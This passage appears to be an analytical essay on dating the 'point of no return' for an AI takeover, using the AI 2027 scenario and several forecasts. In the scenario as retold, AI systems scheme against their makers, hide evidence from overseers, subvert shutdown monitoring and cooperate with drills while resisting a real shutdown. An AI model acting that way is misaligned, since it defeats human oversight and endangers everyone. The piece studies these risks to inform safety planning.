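A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was fast by ancient standards. It would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times if sustained from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. World population growth also roughly doubled after 1500, though those figures are less certain.

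Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because that was when an observer could first have recognised the new trend, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. By his figures, world output grew 0.4% a year in the late seventeenth century. But he accepted that the precedent gave less support than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return.

The precedent also depends on treating people outside Europe as one planner with one outcome to prevent. Cortés conquered Mexico long before 1700, whereas Japan never came under European rule. Most colonies later became independent, so European rule was reversible, even if much of Europe's cultural influence was not. A historian could therefore date the point of no return differently for each people and for each thing it stood to lose.

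### Dating one takeover in several ways

A story makes it easier to see how much the definition matters, because nobody disputes the events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could take over the world by 2030. It also has an ending in which humans keep control, but the dates below come from the ending in which the race to build better AI continues.

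In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against its makers. Staff find worrying signs, but a committee of company and government representatives decides to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to much of the US government. In 2030 a later system kills almost everyone.

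| Point of no return defined as the time when | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| Oversight is too weak to stop OpenBrain from building a misaligned Agent-4 | Between April and September 2027 |
| The committee clears Agent-4 | October 2027 |
| The US president turns down a treaty to pause | November 2027 |
| Humans can no longer shut the AI down | After December 2027, and by late 2029 |
| AI no longer needs human labour | Late 2029 or early 2030 |
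| The takeover is complete | Mid-2030 |

In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland assign 10 of the 200 OpenBrain researchers in the secret project to alignment and 140 to making the systems more capable. By April 2027 OpenBrain can't tell from its tests whether Agent-3 has the right goals, but it uses Agent-3 to help align the next model, Agent-4. More work on alignment might have prevented Agent-4 from turning against OpenBrain. But missing that opportunity is a point of no return for the takeover only if nobody could stop Agent-4 later.

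The committee still has that chance in October, when it votes six to four to keep Agent-4 in use. The decision would have been reversed if two members had switched sides. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

The vote doesn't remove the committee's power, and its members could change their minds in November. They don't, because Agent-5 makes sure they never see alarming evidence. The takeover is still avoidable, but the committee has lost most of its chance to recognise that it should act. In the same month, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because his country is winning. October is therefore too early a point of no return for the two governments acting together.

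*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off then, which is why it doesn't attempt a coup. In August, officials had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity. By mid-2028 the AI has subverted the monitoring, so nobody would detect anything. The story doesn't specify when a shutdown attempt would start to fail, but by late 2029 everyone knows that the AI systems would win a fight.

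In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them, but it waits longer than it needs to so that it is sure of winning. AI systems therefore arguably hold decisive power by late 2029, months before anyone knows that a takeover has happened.

The dates in the table are up to three years apart, although the events are the same in every row. If a safety measure takes two years to build, engineers would have to start by October 2025 to have it ready for the committee's vote. They could start as late as autumn 2027 and still finish before AI can do without human workers, but the measure might be useless by then.

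Economic output is already soaring by December 2027, two months after the vote. So in a story that Kokotajlo helped write more than four years after his essay, growth speeds up at about the same time as the point of no return. This is compatible with the essay, which allowed for either to come first, but it isn't an example of a long gap between them.

The dates aren't evidence about the real world. According to a note now in *AI 2027*, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

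### What current forecasts measure

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave a median forecast of mid-2028 for an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 three months earlier. Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen faster progress in coding than they expected.

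The automated coder is a milestone in AI capability that may help bring about a point of no return, but estimating the date of one from the other takes further assumptions. In *AI 2027*, seven months pass between a similar milestone in March and the committee's vote in October. If Kokotajlo's median is right and the rest of the scenario keeps its original pace, the vote comes in early 2029. If progress between the two events could be up to five times slower or faster, the vote could come any time from late summer 2028 to mid-2031.

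In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a much later milestone, self-sufficiency, when an AI population could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra, who now works at the research organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

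Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than he expected, and he doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work for years without expensive repairs. He also thinks workers in chip factories know many things that aren't in any textbook. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, and expects AI to learn such work through training and experiment. She also thinks AI might design small, partly biological machines instead of relying on humanoid robots.

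Self-sufficiency is a deadline for one intervention, refusing to work, because a strike can't stop an AI population that doesn't need human workers. It comes too late to be a general deadline. Cotra and Lee agree that AI systems could use human workers long before they could replace them all. Lee imagines people with cameras and earpieces carrying out an AI's instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She points out that if they needed only a few thousand, an AI could rely on people who helped it willingly or under threat.

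Forecasts of permanent disempowerment concern the final outcome. In 2024, for example, Critch forecast a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out. If a survey asked experts for the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2100, their answers wouldn't show when they think people could last prevent it. DitchAI's countdown, by contrast, is presented as showing how much time is left to act.

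| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within ten years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | 50% within 50 years |
| Critch | Humanity cedes control and dies out | 50%, with most of the loss of control between 2030 and 2040 |
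| DitchAI | Time left to act | Until 9 October 2027 |

These dates can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Kokotajlo is more worried than Critch, or that DitchAI is the most pessimistic. New test results can move a median forecast for the automated coder by 18 months, even if people are no more or less able to prevent a takeover. Critch's 50% includes his guess about whether people will act in time, whereas a point of no return depends on whether they still could.

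Because of that difference, a forecast can combine a low risk with an early deadline. Suppose one expert thinks that only a treaty signed by 2029 can prevent a takeover, but is 95% sure that governments will sign one and that it will work. This expert puts the risk at 5%. Another thinks governments could prevent a takeover as late as 2040 but probably won't try, and puts the risk at 60%. The first expert's deadline is 11 years earlier, despite the lower risk. A reader who assumes the higher risk is more urgent will work on the wrong problem first.

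### Questions that someone could settle

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if someone can eventually check their predictions. People could confirm that a takeover like the one in *AI 2027* had happened, if any were left to do so. But they couldn't observe that October 2027 was the point of no return, because that claim depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. Even after a takeover, historians could disagree about whether a shutdown in November would have prevented it.

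Success in preventing a takeover is stronger evidence about whether a forecast of lost control was right than failure is. Suppose an expert declares in 2030 that a takeover can no longer be prevented. If people prevent it in 2032, the expert was probably wrong, unless those people were extraordinarily lucky. If they fail, it may have been too late, or they may have chosen a bad plan.

Forecasters could instead predict whether a named intervention will still be feasible in a given year. For example, independent auditors could answer these questions every January:

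- Can a named company stop every running copy of its most capable model within an hour, on a day that only the auditors know in advance?
- Can inspectors find a hidden test site with 5,000 AI chips within 90 days?
- Can a government ministry work for a week without AI and still make all its payments?
- How many people have to keep working for the largest data centres to stay in operation?

A forecaster could then predict the first year in which the company fails the shutdown test or the inspectors miss the site. Cotra already wants researchers to track how many people AI systems depend on over time.

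The answers to these questions help estimate when a point of no return would occur, but they don't give its date. A failed test is strong evidence that people can't rely on the intervention until someone repairs it. A successful test is weaker evidence that they can, because an AI system trying to stay in operation might cooperate with a drill but resist a real shutdown. Agent-5, for example, would have had a strong reason to pass such a test. The auditors could partly correct for this by having human experts or another AI system try to defeat the shutdown.

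Forecasters can also attach a condition, such as "if governments sign a treaty by 2029, will inspectors find an illegal training site by 2032?" If governments don't sign, the judge cancels the question. But comparing answers under different conditions can be misleading. Governments might sign a treaty only after a frightening accident, and the world would then be more dangerous in the cases with a treaty, even if the treaty helped.

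### Planning with a table of deadlines

Planners could use these answers to keep a table of interventions, each with its own deadline, like the launch windows for the asteroid. In the following example, all numbers are invented, and each date means the start of that year. The example assumes that it is now 2027 and that the four interventions succeed or fail independently.

| Intervention | Who can start it | Lead time | Must take effect by | Last useful start | Chance of success |
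|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | Governments | 5 years | 2033 | 2028 | 40% |
| Better tests for hidden goals | Researchers | 3 years | 2033 | 2030 | 25% |
| Shutdown mechanisms in data centres | Companies and regulators | 2 years | 2034 | 2032 | 20% |
| Crews trained to cut the power by hand | Electricity companies | 1 year | 2035 | 2034 | 5% |

If people start all four interventions in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. Without the treaty, it is 43%. The chance is 24% if people start nothing until after 2030, and 5% if they start nothing until after 2032. From 2034 onward, none of the interventions in the table can help.

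With a threshold of 1%, the point of no return is 2034. Suppose an adviser tells a government only this date, and the government waits for better evidence until 2033. Its only option then is to train crews to cut the power, so its chance of success is 5% instead of 66%, even though the adviser's date was correct.

A foundation that considers it too late once the chance of preventing a takeover falls below 50% would put the point of no return at 2028, and it would also be correct. Suppose it learns in 2029 that governments have missed that date, so it stops funding work on AI risk. The chance of preventing a takeover is still 43% with research that the foundation could have paid for, but only 24% without it. Its managers might have chosen differently if they had asked what they could still start instead of whether it was too late.

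The table also shows that in 2027 the treaty is the most urgent intervention to start, because its deadline is only a year away and missing it would do more harm than missing any other. Electricity companies still shouldn't wait until 2034 to train their crews, because the danger may arrive sooner than expected. Training early wouldn't take effort away from the treaty, since these companies can't negotiate one.

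Each deadline is uncertain, and the planner should allow for that when choosing a start date. Suppose the treaty is equally likely to take four or six years. A government that starts in 2028, the latest date based on the five-year average, has only an even chance of finishing by 2033. To be sure of finishing in time, it has to start by 2027.
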